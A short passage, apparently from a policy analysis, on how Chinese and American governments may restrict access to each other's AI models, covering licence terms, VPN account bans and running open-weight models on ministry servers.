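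Beijing could also restrict access. The House committees cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. They also note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A ministry that expects to need a Chinese model should therefore download it early and keep the licence that came with it.

A Chinese ministry has more trouble consulting the best American models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and OpenAI banned one group of probable Chinese users who had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A ministry that used a VPN could lose its account during a crisis, after the company had seen its questions. Running an American open-weight model on the ministry's own servers is safer, but those models are weaker.
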